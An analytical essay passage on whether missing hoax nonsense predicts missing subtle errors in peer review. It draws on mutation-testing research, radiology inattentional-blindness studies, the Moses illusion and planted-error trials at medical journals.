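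The same thing happens if reviewers catch errors on each rung of the ladder only with some probability. Suppose that every reviewer reads the paper, and that half are strong and half weak. Strong reviewers catch 99 per cent of nonsense and 50 per cent of subtle errors, while weak reviewers catch 88 per cent and 5 per cent. A reviewer picked at random has a 27.5 per cent chance of catching a subtle error. That chance falls to about 8 per cent if the reviewer misses the nonsense and rises to about 29 per cent if the reviewer catches it.

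Missing the nonsense can also seem more predictive than it is. In the example with 100 reviewers, someone who predicted that every reviewer would miss the subtle error would be right 82 times without running a hoax. If most reviewers miss most subtle errors, as Smith's figures suggest, then it will usually be correct to predict that a reviewer who missed the nonsense will miss the subtle error, but the same is true of a reviewer who caught the nonsense. The useful comparison is how often each group misses the subtle error.

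### Shared causes

One explanation for this pattern is that the same conditions cause reviewers to miss both nonsense and subtle errors. They may be short of time, get no reward for checking, trust the authors, or defer to technical language.

Smith reports that during his years at the *BMJ*, reviewers spent an average of more than two hours on a paper, and some spent as many as 20. He thinks a proper review takes several hours. The journal paid £50 a review, or less than £25 an hour for the average reviewer, whose market rate was over £100. The *BMJ* was unusual in paying at all. Most journals reveal reviewers' names only to editors, so most reviewers don't get public or academic credit either. These figures are over twenty years old and come from one journal, but the more recent article *Rethinking peer review in medicine* also attributes inadequate reviews to lack of time and training.

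However, a reviewer with two hours can see within minutes that a SCIgen paper is meaningless, but may still run out of time before asking where the 1,200 patients in the dressing trial came from. Similarly, a flat £50 gives a reviewer no reason to redo a division, but writing "this is nonsense" is the quickest way to earn it. So a reviewer too rushed to notice gibberish will almost certainly miss the wrong denominator too, but the ordinary shortage of time that Smith describes would mainly cause reviewers to miss the denominator error.

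Trust in authors also explains some failures of review better than others. Smith remembers reviews by referees who had scanned the paper at an airport and were sure it was excellent because the author was a first-class researcher, though such reviews had become rare by the time he left the *BMJ*. As a young editor he wanted to reject a paper by the philosopher Karl Popper, but it was published because of Popper's reputation, and he now thinks the journal was right to publish it. That kind of trust could easily stop someone from checking the dressing trial. It doesn't explain Bohannon's acceptances well, because his authors were fictitious and so had no reputation.

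Referees also generally have to take the data on trust, whereas they can see that a sentence is meaningless without any data. The *BMJ* reserved the right to ask for raw data, did so once or twice, and found that reviewing it was difficult, expensive and slow.

Deference to technical language is the best candidate explanation for why attentive readers miss nonsense. The editors of *Social Text* printed physics they didn't understand, and people who do that would presumably print a false equation too. But they might still notice a wrong percentage for 180 patients out of 2,000, since checking it takes no technical knowledge. If deference is the cause, accepting a hoax paper would be a good predictor of missing errors in specialist material and a much worse one elsewhere.

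### The coupling effect in software testing

Programmers face a similar problem when they want to know how good their tests are. A test runs part of a program and checks the result against the right answer. The usual way to evaluate them resembles a planted-error test. Researchers make many copies of a program and put a small fault into each, such as a plus changed to a minus or a deleted line. They call the altered copies mutants, and the share that a set of tests detects is its mutation score.

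DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) proposed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that tests which uncover simple errors are in many cases also effective at uncovering much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect. *The Theory of Composite Faults*, by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, states more carefully that tests which detect all the simple faults in a program will detect a high percentage of the complex ones.

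This claim is that catching simple faults predicts catching complex ones, whereas the argument about hoaxes is that missing nonsense predicts missing subtle errors. Neither claim implies the other. On the reviewers' ladder, for instance, everyone who misses the gibberish misses the harder errors, but most reviewers who catch the gibberish also miss some of the harder errors. Still, a positive correlation between catching simple and complex faults would lend some support to both claims, so studies of real faults are relevant.

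Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared a set of tests with and without the one test that exposed it. They counted the fault as coupled to simple ones if adding that test also raised the mutation score, as it did for 73 per cent of the faults.

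They then looked at code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run. Coverage is close to engagement, since a test can't find a fault in code it never runs. When the extra test ran new code, it raised the mutation score in 94 per cent of cases and caught 28 more mutants on average. When it ran no new code, it raised the score in 59 per cent of cases and caught two more. Much of the coupling therefore came from coverage, but the correlation between catching mutants and catching real faults held up when they controlled for it.

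For 63 faults, about 17 per cent, coupling failed and Just and colleagues could think of no standard type of mutation that would have helped. In 37 of these, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, so the fix meant changing or rewriting the method rather than correcting a slip. The closest equivalent in a manuscript is a study whose numbers are all right but whose design can't answer its question.

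Later studies give different figures, partly because they define coupling differently. Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque (2022), in *Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults*, used newer tools on 337 faults from 15 projects and found at least one coupled mutant for 80.7 per cent of them. Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, used a stricter definition, which required a mutant to make exactly the same tests fail as the real fault, and for the same reasons. Only 51 per cent of their 144 faults had such a mutant.

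Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) raise the most serious challenge in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* They point out that larger test sets catch more mutants and more real faults. When they compared sets of the same size, the correlation between catching mutants and catching real faults became weak, although the sets with the highest mutation scores still caught significantly more real faults than random sets did. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) summarises three other studies as agreeing that mutants are good stand-ins for real faults, which makes the evidence sound more settled than it is.

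The counterpart of size for reviewers is the number of things they check. Papadakis and colleagues' result suggests that reviewers who catch more obvious errors could also catch more subtle ones mainly because they check more, rather than because they are more skilled. The difference matters to anyone who wants to say that missing a hoax reveals a lack of skill, though it may not matter to an editor who only wants to predict which reviewers will miss things.

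### Where the analogy with reviewers breaks down

A mutant is a working program with one small fault in it. Gay and Salahirad note that a useful mutant must compile, meaning the computer can turn it into something that runs, and must not make tests fail trivially. A SCIgen paper is more like a file that doesn't compile. A sound paper with one flipped sign is the closest thing to a mutant in peer review, so the coupling studies are better evidence about planted-error tests than about nonsense hoaxes.

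Realism matters a lot even among mutants. Papadakis and colleagues found that fewer than 1 per cent of their mutants behaved like real faults, and *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) argues that only mutants resembling real bugs reveal much about a set of tests. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) reports that mutants written by language models resemble real bugs more closely than traditional ones do. But Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. If the same is true of manuscripts, the reviewers in Smith's tests may do better on ordinary mistakes.

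Tests are also far more consistent than people. Just and colleagues threw out automatically generated tests that gave different results from one run to the next. A mutation score summarises many mutants, whereas a hoax usually gives each reviewer one paper on one day. And a test compares the program's output with a known right answer, but the reviewer of the dressing trial isn't told that the infection rate should be 9 per cent.

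The analogy does hold in one respect, since passing tests, like passing review, does not guarantee correctness. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele and Saad (2026) give a language model a correct program and its basic tests, and ask for a faulty version that still passes them. A larger set of tests then confirms which of the versions that pass contain real bugs. They conclude that this is an effective way to find weaknesses in the original tests.

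### Venues and people

The prediction is much safer for a venue than for a person, who may miss gibberish once because of a bad week. A venue with no working review will keep missing errors of every kind until someone changes how it works.

How much a venue's failure reveals about the people involved depends on how many of them judged the paper. At the *BMJ* in Smith's time, an editor screened each submission, and the journal usually sent those that passed to one outside reviewer. Papers that still looked promising went to a committee of one or two editors, two other members (mostly practising doctors) and a statistician, all of whom were supposed to have read every word. Nonsense that got through all this would reflect badly on everyone involved, whereas at a journal where one editor decides alone, it would reflect badly only on that editor.

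The number of readers also affects whether a journal catches subtle errors. Suppose each reader has a 25 per cent chance of noticing a given error, independently of the others, and anyone who notices it can persuade the rest. With six readers, the chance that the journal catches the error is 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82 per cent. With two, it is about 44 per cent. Smith's figure of about a quarter is for individual reviewers, so it doesn't measure how often journals catch errors. The gap between six readers and two would be smaller if readers missed errors for a shared reason, such as trust in the same famous author.

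*What is open peer review?*, a systematic review, gives some support to Language Log's point that a journal can keep out nonsense and still print flawed work. It reports that eminent journals seem to be no better than others at detecting major methodological failings, though it cites only one study for this. It also reports that reviewers of the same paper agree only slightly more than they would by chance. One reviewer's failure is therefore weak evidence about the next reviewer, even at the same journal.

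An editor needs a reviewer's record on several papers to predict how well that person will review. Qualifications can't replace that record. *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* describes a study that looked for types of formal training or experience that predicted review quality and found none. The *BMJ* graded reviews on a four-point scale and generally didn't go back to anyone who had received the lowest grade.

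## The case that detection depends on the kind of error

Reviewer F, the imaginary statistician who recomputes every rate in the tables but doesn't check the prose, is an exception if errors fall on a single scale from obvious to subtle. According to the third answer, most reviewers are a little like F. They do some kinds of checking and skip others, and each kind exposes different errors. A reviewer can therefore miss nonsense and catch a wrong denominator, or do the reverse, so there is no such scale.

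Psychologists who study how doctors read medical images come closest to stating this view. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) conclude in *The invisible breast cancer* that a clinician may overlook clear signs of an abnormality unrelated to the reason for the scan. They don't discuss peer review, so applying their conclusion to manuscripts is an inference.

### Five acts of checking

A reviewer can check a manuscript in at least five ways. The table pairs each check with an error it would expose in the dressing trial. The wrong infection rate is the original error, and the other four are new.

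| Act of checking | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Reading for sense | A sentence in the discussion claims that the dressing hospitalises its own logarithm |
| Comparing distant passages | Nurses check the wounds on day 10 in the methods section and on day 30 in a table heading |
| Recomputing a number | 180 infections among 2,000 patients appear as 15 per cent |
| Opening a cited source | The introduction cites an earlier trial in favour of the dressing, but that trial found no benefit |
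| Noticing that something is absent | The manuscript never explains how surgeons decided who got the new dressing |

A reviewer who reads only for sense will question the logarithm but accept everything else, because 15 per cent is a sensible infection rate. Even a reviewer who knows nothing about wounds could find that error by redoing the division. A reviewer who never opens the references will miss an error in the account of the earlier trial, whether the account is slightly wrong or the opposite of the truth. Missing information is harder to detect because the reviewer has to know beforehand what a trial report should contain. Litvak relied on this when he deleted information from his psychology papers to make the planted errors harder to find.

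Some errors require two checks to detect. To catch the wrong infection rate, a reviewer has to compare distant passages and recompute a number, and will miss the error if they skip either check.

The two-factor model gave each reviewer one figure for engagement. The third answer needs one for each act:

chance of reporting an error = chance of performing the act that exposes it × skill at that act

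Suppose F reads the prose of one manuscript in five and recomputes the tables of nine in ten, with a skill of 0.95 at both. F will report 19 per cent of absurd sentences and about 86 per cent of wrong rates. F's poor record on nonsense limits only the detection of errors that reading for sense exposes, whereas in the two-factor model it would have kept every other detection rate low. If F never opens a manuscript, however, F misses errors of every kind.

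### The gorilla in the lung scan

In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT images for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. In the last set they had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it. More than half of those 20 had looked straight at it, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of this and 13 other papers. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected in full view while concentrating on another task.

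Later studies got similar results. In one, 699 anaesthetists and trainees assessed simulated patients, and only 34 reported a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart on a chest x-ray. In another, 51 chiropractic students saw three x-rays with gorillas of different densities, and between 10 and 20 per cent reported each gorilla.

But finding gorillas is not part of a radiologist's job, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real abnormality. They asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules in a series of scans, the last of which also showed a breast tumour 9.1 centimetres across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. Thirty-three missed the tumour. The researchers then gave 30 other radiologists the same scan and a list of possible abnormalities, including a breast mass, and asked which were present. Only one missed the tumour.

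The radiologists who missed the tumour did about as well at their assigned task as those who saw it, finding 58 per cent of the nodules on average compared with 60 per cent. The two groups also had about the same experience, at 12 and 13 years. By the researchers' statistical standard, this is moderate evidence that neither nodule detection nor experience made a difference to whether they saw the tumour.

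This is the best evidence for the third answer, because experts found small things they were looking for but missed a large one they weren't looking for. But it comes from a single scan in a laboratory, where no patient's health was at stake. The list also gave the second group a strong hint to look for a breast mass. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists train to detect findings outside the main purpose of a scan and may have search strategies for them, so they might do better in a hospital than when told only to mark nodules.

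The location of the abnormality may also have mattered. The same scan showed swollen lymph nodes, which only 15 of the 50 radiologists missed. The nodes were inside the chest wall, where the radiologists were searching, while the breast tumour was outside it. Similarly, a reviewer recomputing a table might notice another fault in that table but miss one in the discussion.

### A television quote in a medical report

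Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, ran a similar test with text, which is closer to what reviewers read. They gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. For 44 of the physicians, one report contained a line from the television series *Doctor Who*: "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead." For the other 46, the line in the same place, between two sentences about bones, was about normal pupils, which belongs in an eye examination. Thirty-three of the 44 physicians (75 per cent) picked out the quote, but only 10 of the 46 (22 per cent) picked out the sentence about pupils.

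More physicians caught the more blatant intrusion, which seems to support the ladder. But each physician saw only one of the two sentences, so the experiment can't show whether those who missed the quote would also have missed the sentence about pupils. The ladder and the third answer make different predictions about that.

The result also fits poorly with the first answer. A quarter of the physicians who were shown the quote didn't report it, although they were reading for content. But one absurd sentence is much easier to miss than a whole paper of them, and some physicians may have noticed the quote without writing anything down. Only one participant mentioned contacting the radiology department about the inserted text. Another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face.

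### The Moses illusion

When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this illusion in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that Erickson and Mattson warned people that some questions might be faulty, but those who had the relevant knowledge still answered the faulty ones as if nothing were wrong 52 per cent of the time. People were more likely to miss a wrong name if it was close in meaning to the right one, and the illusion disappeared when "Nixon" replaced "Moses".

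A common explanation is that readers check a sentence against memory only until enough of it fits. They can miss that a question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah, because the ark, the animals and a man from the Bible all fit. A reviewer could overlook the mistaken use of "incidence" where the data show prevalence, a related measure of how common a disease is, but would be less likely to overlook "kidneys" in a sentence about logarithms.

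People miss these errors mainly because they don't compare what the question says with what they know, not because they lack the knowledge. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 people a multiple-choice version with 40 questions, half of them faulty, and afterwards asked outright for each key fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark. The participants knew the answer 73 per cent of the time. Even when they knew the fact, they still missed the error about half the time.

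Changing the task can help people notice the same error. In another of Erickson and Mattson's experiments, people judged whether statements beginning with the wrong name were true or false, and the illusion rate fell to 26.5 per cent. The experiment changed both the form of the task and the position of the name, so either might explain the improvement.

The errors in the illusion do differ in difficulty, since Nixon is easier to notice than Moses. This is consistent with the third answer, under which errors can be ranked by difficulty within one act, such as reading for sense, but not across all five.

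### Errors that seldom occur

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe and colleagues found that observers missed 30 per cent of the targets in a visual search when targets appeared in 1 per cent of trials, compared with 7 per cent when they appeared in 50 per cent. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures and lists later studies that found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage images and mammograms. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

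The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

Part of the low-prevalence effect may come from how people respond rather than what they see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some experiments people get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button and press it too soon. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift in criterion, meaning how much evidence people want before they report a target. Peer reviewers have no "absent" button, but their criterion could shift in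 the same way. A reviewer who has read hundreds of overstated conclusions and never knowingly seen an invented table would probably be quick to object to an overstated conclusion and slow to suspect an invented table, even if the table were the more blatant fault.

These searches resemble reviewing in one respect, which is that the material stays in view until the expert moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with older vigilance studies, in which the signal appeared only briefly. But a reviewer can spend hours on a manuscript, return to it the next day, and look things up, whereas the radiologists in the breast-tumour experiment spent about two minutes on the critical scan. Reviewers therefore have many more chances to notice something unexpected, so the percentages from these experiments shouldn't be applied to them.

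Finding one error can also change the search for the next. Radiologists who have found one abnormality are less likely to find another in the same image. But Hults and colleagues argue that people who have spotted one unexpected object will start looking for more. It isn't clear which effect would be larger in a test that plants nine major errors in one paper. Some reviewers may stop on purpose once they have enough to reject the paper, as Greenhalgh did after naming three fatal flaws.

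### Which errors a hoax result covers

If the third answer is right, whether an error is obvious depends on what the reader is looking for. The breast tumour was obvious to radiologists with "breast mass" on their list. Similarly, hoaxers know where the errors are because they put them there, so they may overestimate how easily a reviewer will find them.

If detection depends on the kind of error, a hoax result applies only to errors that the same checks would expose. A reviewer who missed the faults in Bohannon's lichen paper had failed to compare a caption with a graph and to notice that the control cells lacked alcohol. That failure is evidence that the reviewer would miss similar faults in other papers, but not that they would miss a division error or a false citation.

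This also suggests another explanation for the 62 journals that accepted the paper after sending only superficial comments. Their reviewers may have read it carefully and known what a control group is for, but been checking layout and reference style. A reviewer doing that can notice that a graph's labels are too small without asking whether the data support the caption.

The gorilla experiments are much less useful for explaining how a SCIgen paper gets accepted. A radiologist can examine the lungs without noticing the gorilla because the rest of the scan is normal. A SCIgen paper is gibberish throughout, so a reviewer who performs almost any of the five acts, such as recomputing a number or comparing two passages, should notice. Accepting such a paper therefore still suggests that nobody performed them. The third answer is more convincing for hoaxes that contain a few absurdities in otherwise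 readable work.

### General care and knowledge

One can reply that some reviewers catch more errors of every kind because they are more careful, and so check more things, or better informed, and so check them better. If so, missing one kind of error is still evidence that a reviewer would miss other kinds.

This is partly right, at least when people know what they are searching for. Hults and colleagues cite research in which conscientiousness predicted how many targets airport baggage screeners missed. But a meta-analysis of 38 articles, which they also describe, found that standard measures of cognitive ability hardly predicted who would notice an unexpected object.

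Expertise has mixed effects on whether people notice something unexpected. In a simulated traffic stop, two-thirds of experienced police officers noticed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 42 per cent of trainees. But when medical students and qualified anaesthetists watched a video of an operation, 83 per cent of the students noticed the patient's head moving, compared with only 42 per cent of the anaesthetists. The students may have known less about what they could safely ignore. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* also argues that expertise can increase inattentional blindness. Many of the medical studies had too few participants to settle the matter.

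Trying harder doesn't always help either. Speckmann and Unkelbach offered some participants up to €12 for correct answers, with deductions for wrong ones. In their two experiments with money, people fell for an average of 7.8 of the 20 faulty questions when the stakes were highest and 8.9 with no money at stake. They chose "don't know" more often but didn't give significantly more correct answers. The money made them more cautious but not noticeably better at spotting the wrong name. Incentives may help more in visual search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, though rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

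The objection has some support because reviewers, unlike the radiologists who missed the gorilla, expect to find errors of some sort. Hults and colleagues distinguish inattentional blindness from divided attention, in which people know that something else might turn up and reserve some attention for it. Reviewing is probably closer to divided attention most of the time, and general ability seems to matter when attention is divided.

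Suppose a reviewer's score on each kind of error is the sum of a general part, for care and knowledge, and an independent part, for the habit of performing the relevant act. If the general part accounts for 30 per cent of the variation among reviewers on each kind, scores on any two kinds will correlate at 0.3, and scores on one will explain only 9 per cent of the variation in the other. If it accounts for 80 per cent, the correlation is 0.8 and the explained variation 64 per cent. The ladder requires a share near 80 per cent, while the third answer is compatible with 30 per cent. Experiments with scans and trivia can't establish the share for reviewers. To estimate it, a tester would have to give the same reviewers several errors of each kind.

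## What attentive human reviewers miss

Planted-error tests at medical journals measure reviewers' skill more directly than a hoax can, because when a reviewer's report discusses a paper's methods, we can be fairly sure that somebody read the paper. In three such tests, reviewers on average reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

### Planted errors in medical papers

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote up a fictitious migraine trial and deliberately included ten major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who returned reports failed to mention about two-thirds of the major errors. Of the 199 who made a recommendation, 117 (59 per cent) wanted to reject the paper, 67 wanted a revision and 15 would have accepted it. The study used only one manuscript, so we can't tell how much the result depends on the particular errors in it.

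In the same year Godlee, Gale and Martyn published an experiment at the *BMJ*. They put eight weaknesses into one paper and sent it to 420 reviewers to test whether hiding the authors' names, or making reviewers sign their reports, would improve reviewing. Neither change affected the number of weaknesses that reviewers mentioned, which averaged two out of eight and ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1 between groups. Only 221 reviewers sent a report, and the 199 who didn't might have done better or worse. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, rate the trial as having a high risk of bias because of these missing reviewers.

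The largest experiment also took place at the *BMJ*. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published trials of ways to organise clinical work, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. Of the 1,256 reviewers they considered, 609 agreed to take part. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, and the journal didn't pay them. Two researchers each counted the major errors the reviewers had reported, without knowing who had written which report, and their counts agreed closely.

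The team's later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), covers 607 reviewers, who found on average 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in each of the three papers, or 29 to 33 per cent. The later averages come from a somewhat better group, because reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found on average 2.11 of its major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. The slight rise may therefore not mean that reviewers improved with practice.

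The error reviewers caught most often in all three papers was biased randomisation, a fault in the procedure that is supposed to assign patients to treatments by chance. They were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. One plausible reason is that anyone who referees trials learns to ask about randomisation, while fewer referees routinely check how a study fits its setting or earlier research. That would agree with the third answer, but the pattern also fits a scale of difficulty on which biased randomisation is simply an easy error to catch.

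### Can these numbers be trusted?

The *BMJ* trial was artificial in ways that could have skewed its results in either direction. Reviewers may have tried less hard because no real author was waiting for their comments, or harder because their reviews would be graded. Some searched the literature and discovered that the papers came from published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, some of these reviewers assumed the papers were therefore good, while others suspected tampering and looked harder. The papers were also much worse than those the *BMJ* normally sends out for review.

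Reviewers also miss faults that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* describes a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. A reporting deficiency is usually missing information, such as how the researchers assigned patients, so it isn't the same as a major error. But the figure gives no reason to think that reviewers do far better with natural faults than with planted ones.

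The trials of human reviewers are also old, and almost all of them come from medicine. A physicist checking a derivation may not miss the same share of errors as a doctor reading a trial. Kevin Boudreau of Northeastern University writes in a chapter revised in January 2026 that scientific evaluation and peer review have had only "limited causal investigation".

### What training changed

The *BMJ* trial was designed to test reviewer training. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, a second received a self-teaching package, and a third received no training. Both kinds of training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial.

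On the next paper, two to three months later, the self-taught reviewers reported 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Trained reviewers therefore caught roughly one more error out of nine. Six months after that, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, at 3.37 and 3.18 against 2.71, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for results on the first paper and for multiple comparisons.

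A more recent review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, similarly concludes that training "may slightly improve" reviewers' ability to detect errors. If inexperience with critical appraisal were the main reason for missing errors, a day of instruction should have helped more. A workshop might not fix a lack of time or the habit of skipping certain checks. However, one day may be too little. Schroter and colleagues note that earlier observational research had linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviews.

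### Readers told to look for discrepancies

In the planted-error tests, reviewers had to assess a whole paper. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues set a much narrower task in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015). They chose a published trial of a stem-cell treatment for heart failure that was already full of discrepancies, and asked 260 people in seven countries to look for them in its tables and figures.

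Some of the discrepancies need only a little arithmetic:

- The paper gives 18.1 per cent as the share of a 200-patient group with a certain lesion. One patient is 0.5 per cent of that group, so no whole number of patients makes 18.1 per cent.
- A measure of oxygen use falls from 1,546 to 1,539, and the table gives the change as −29.3 instead of −7.
- Patients who had died or disappeared from the study come back for follow-up tests.

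The researchers knew of 37 discrepancies when they began, and the readers found two more. The 260 readers could have made 10,140 detections of these 39 discrepancies, and they made 474, or 4.7 per cent. Sixty-two per cent of the readers found no discrepancies, although one person found 26. The scoring was generous, because a reader who pointed out several examples of one type of discrepancy in a table got credit for every discrepancy of that type in the table.

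Readers most often noticed a discrepancy in the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, but 82 per cent of them missed even that. The paper described the two groups of patients as comparable at the start, although their average ejection fractions were 29.4 and 36.1, a highly significant difference. Nobody noticed that the paper's figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on the New York Heart Association scale, which classifies heart failure from 1 to 4. A negative score is as absurd as anything in a SCIgen paper, but readers could see it only by doing the calculation themselves.

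A paper can contradict itself dozens of times and still look normal to a reviewer looking for contradictions. This suggests that incoherence isn't always easier to catch than subtle error.

Half the readers were medical students, which is the most obvious reason not to apply the 95 per cent to referees. The others did better, but their median score was still zero. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task found 11.5 per cent. The researchers recruited whoever was willing at conferences and workplaces, and used only one paper. Readers typically spent about 20 minutes on it, much less than most referees would.

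Another reason for caution is that many readers didn't do what the researchers had asked. Only 78 of the 260 said afterwards that they had searched both main tables for discrepancies. Others had compared the two groups of patients or thought about what the results meant, which is sensible with a trial report but doesn't expose a wrong subtraction. This explains some of the misses. But even if those 78 readers made all 474 detections, they found only 16 per cent of the discrepancies (474 out of 78 × 39). So if their accounts are accurate, the readers who did the right check still missed at least 84 per cent.

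People who practise this kind of reading seem to do much better. Cole, Nowbar and colleagues (2015), in *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, had three scientists search 100 trial reports. They typically spent 23 minutes on each, hardly longer than the 260 readers had spent on one. On average, each scientist found 46 per cent of the discrepancies on the final list. This overstates their success, because the list leaves out any discrepancy that everybody missed. The two groups also read different papers. But the scientists had worked on such discrepancies before and knew which types to look for, which probably explains a good part of the gap.

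The same study suggests that discrepancies are worth finding. Journals had retracted half of the 100 reports it examined, and these contained 348 of the 479 discrepancies. But 24 of the 50 unretracted reports also had at least one, so a discrepancy is a reason to ask the authors for their data rather than proof that the paper is unreliable.

Peer review caught a subtle problem in the 260-reader study itself, of a kind that a count of planted errors would not measure. The researchers had originally counted a missing asterisk beside a significant result in a table as a discrepancy. Their referees pointed out that this didn't fit the definition of a discrepancy that the readers had received, so it was unfair to count it as a miss. The researchers agreed and removed most of these cases.

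### Errors that reviewers notice but don't report

Greenhalgh, who named three fatal flaws in a *BMJ* test paper and stopped there, objects to the whole method. She is sure that many other reviewers stopped early too, because they are busy and one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper. She also thinks the journal treated reviewing as the technical task of spotting errors, when it is a matter of interpretation and judgement. Her experience fits the 1998 experiment, which used eight errors and included some reviewers who didn't know about the study.

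Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had found enough to condemn the paper, and so may have noticed more than they reported.

We can test this objection on the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection. Schroter and colleagues found that they reported fewer errors than the reviewers who did. For each of the three papers, fewer than 40 per cent of them mentioned the biased randomisation, compared with over 60 per cent of those who recommended rejection. A reviewer who wants a paper revised has no reason to stop at three flaws, since the authors can only correct the ones they hear about. If stopping early were the main reason for the low scores, these reviewers should therefore have reported more errors.

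Most of the others probably didn't notice that the randomisation was biased. It is hard to believe that they saw it, decided that the paper was still publishable, and didn't tell the authors. On the first paper, 30 per cent of the reviewers who went on to complete the study and 42 per cent of those who dropped out didn't recommend rejection.

But this test doesn't show what the other reviewers noticed. People who notice a fatal flaw tend to reject the paper, so those who missed the flaws are overrepresented among the reviewers who didn't reject it, and their low scores can't represent everyone's. A reviewer who rejected the paper and listed three errors may have noticed only those three or as many as all nine.

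To test whether reviewers overlook errors or stop looking once they have enough to reject a paper, an editor could ask them for a complete list of errors, paying for each correct one and deducting for false alarms. The 260-reader study comes closest to this. Its readers were asked only to find discrepancies, not to judge the paper, so they couldn't have stopped because they had found enough to reject it. They could still have stopped out of boredom, though, and they weren't paid for each discrepancy they found.

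### Finding the errors and reaching the right verdict

Greenhalgh's other point is that an editor mainly needs to know whether to publish the paper, and a reviewer can get that right without finding most of its errors. This holds even if reviewers failed to notice most of the errors they didn't report.

The training results show that reviewers can get better at deciding whether to reject a paper without getting much better at reporting its errors. On the second paper, untrained reviewers failed to report 76 per cent of the major errors, and self-taught reviewers failed to report 65 per cent. But the share who wrongly failed to recommend rejection was two-thirds lower among self-taught reviewers, at 8 per cent compared with 24 per cent.

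The training may have helped reviewers see that the errors they had found were fatal. Or it may have made them harsher in general, which would also improve their record in a trial where every paper deserved rejection. We can't tell which, because the trial didn't include a sound paper for comparison. In the 1998 *BMJ* experiment, hiding the authors' names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, although reviewers found about as many weaknesses either way. The estimate was imprecise, and the true effect could have been close to nothing. If the effect was real, verdicts can change for reasons that have little to do with which errors a reviewer has found.

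Test papers with many errors also make it unusually easy to reach the right verdict. A reviewer with a 29 per cent chance of reporting any single major error has a 95 per cent chance of reporting at least one of nine, if the chances are independent.

The 95 per cent is probably too high for the real reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors they found in the first paper, but it would be about 1.4 if each reviewer had an independent 29 per cent chance of finding each error. So more reviewers reported many errors, and more reported few or none, than chance would explain. Still, a reviewer could reject a paper with nine fatal flaws after finding any one of them.

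The dressing trial has only one flaw, a wrong denominator, so a reviewer who misses it can't reach the right verdict by finding another. The rejection rates in these experiments are therefore little help in estimating how often reviewers would stop an otherwise good paper with one fatal mistake. The detection rate is a better guide for such papers.

### Three reviewers instead of one

Most editors can ask more than one person. At the first paper's average of 2.58 errors out of nine, a reviewer has a 0.287 chance of reporting any given error. If three reviewers work independently and the editor combines their reports, the chance that at least one of them reports it is:

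1 − (1 − 0.287)³ ≈ 0.64

Three randomly chosen reviewers with that average would together report between five and six of the nine errors, a lot more than a single reviewer would. This is an upper limit because the calculation treats all nine errors as equally easy to catch.

We know they aren't. If every reviewer tends to catch the same few errors, a second and third report mostly repeat the first. The next table keeps the average at 2.58 errors caught per reviewer and changes only the chance of catching each of the nine errors. The numbers in the second and third rows are invented.

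| Chance that one reviewer reports each error | Three reviewers report | Six reviewers report |
|---|---|---|
| 29% for all nine | 64% of errors | 87% |
| 60% for three, 13% for the other six | 54% | 71% |
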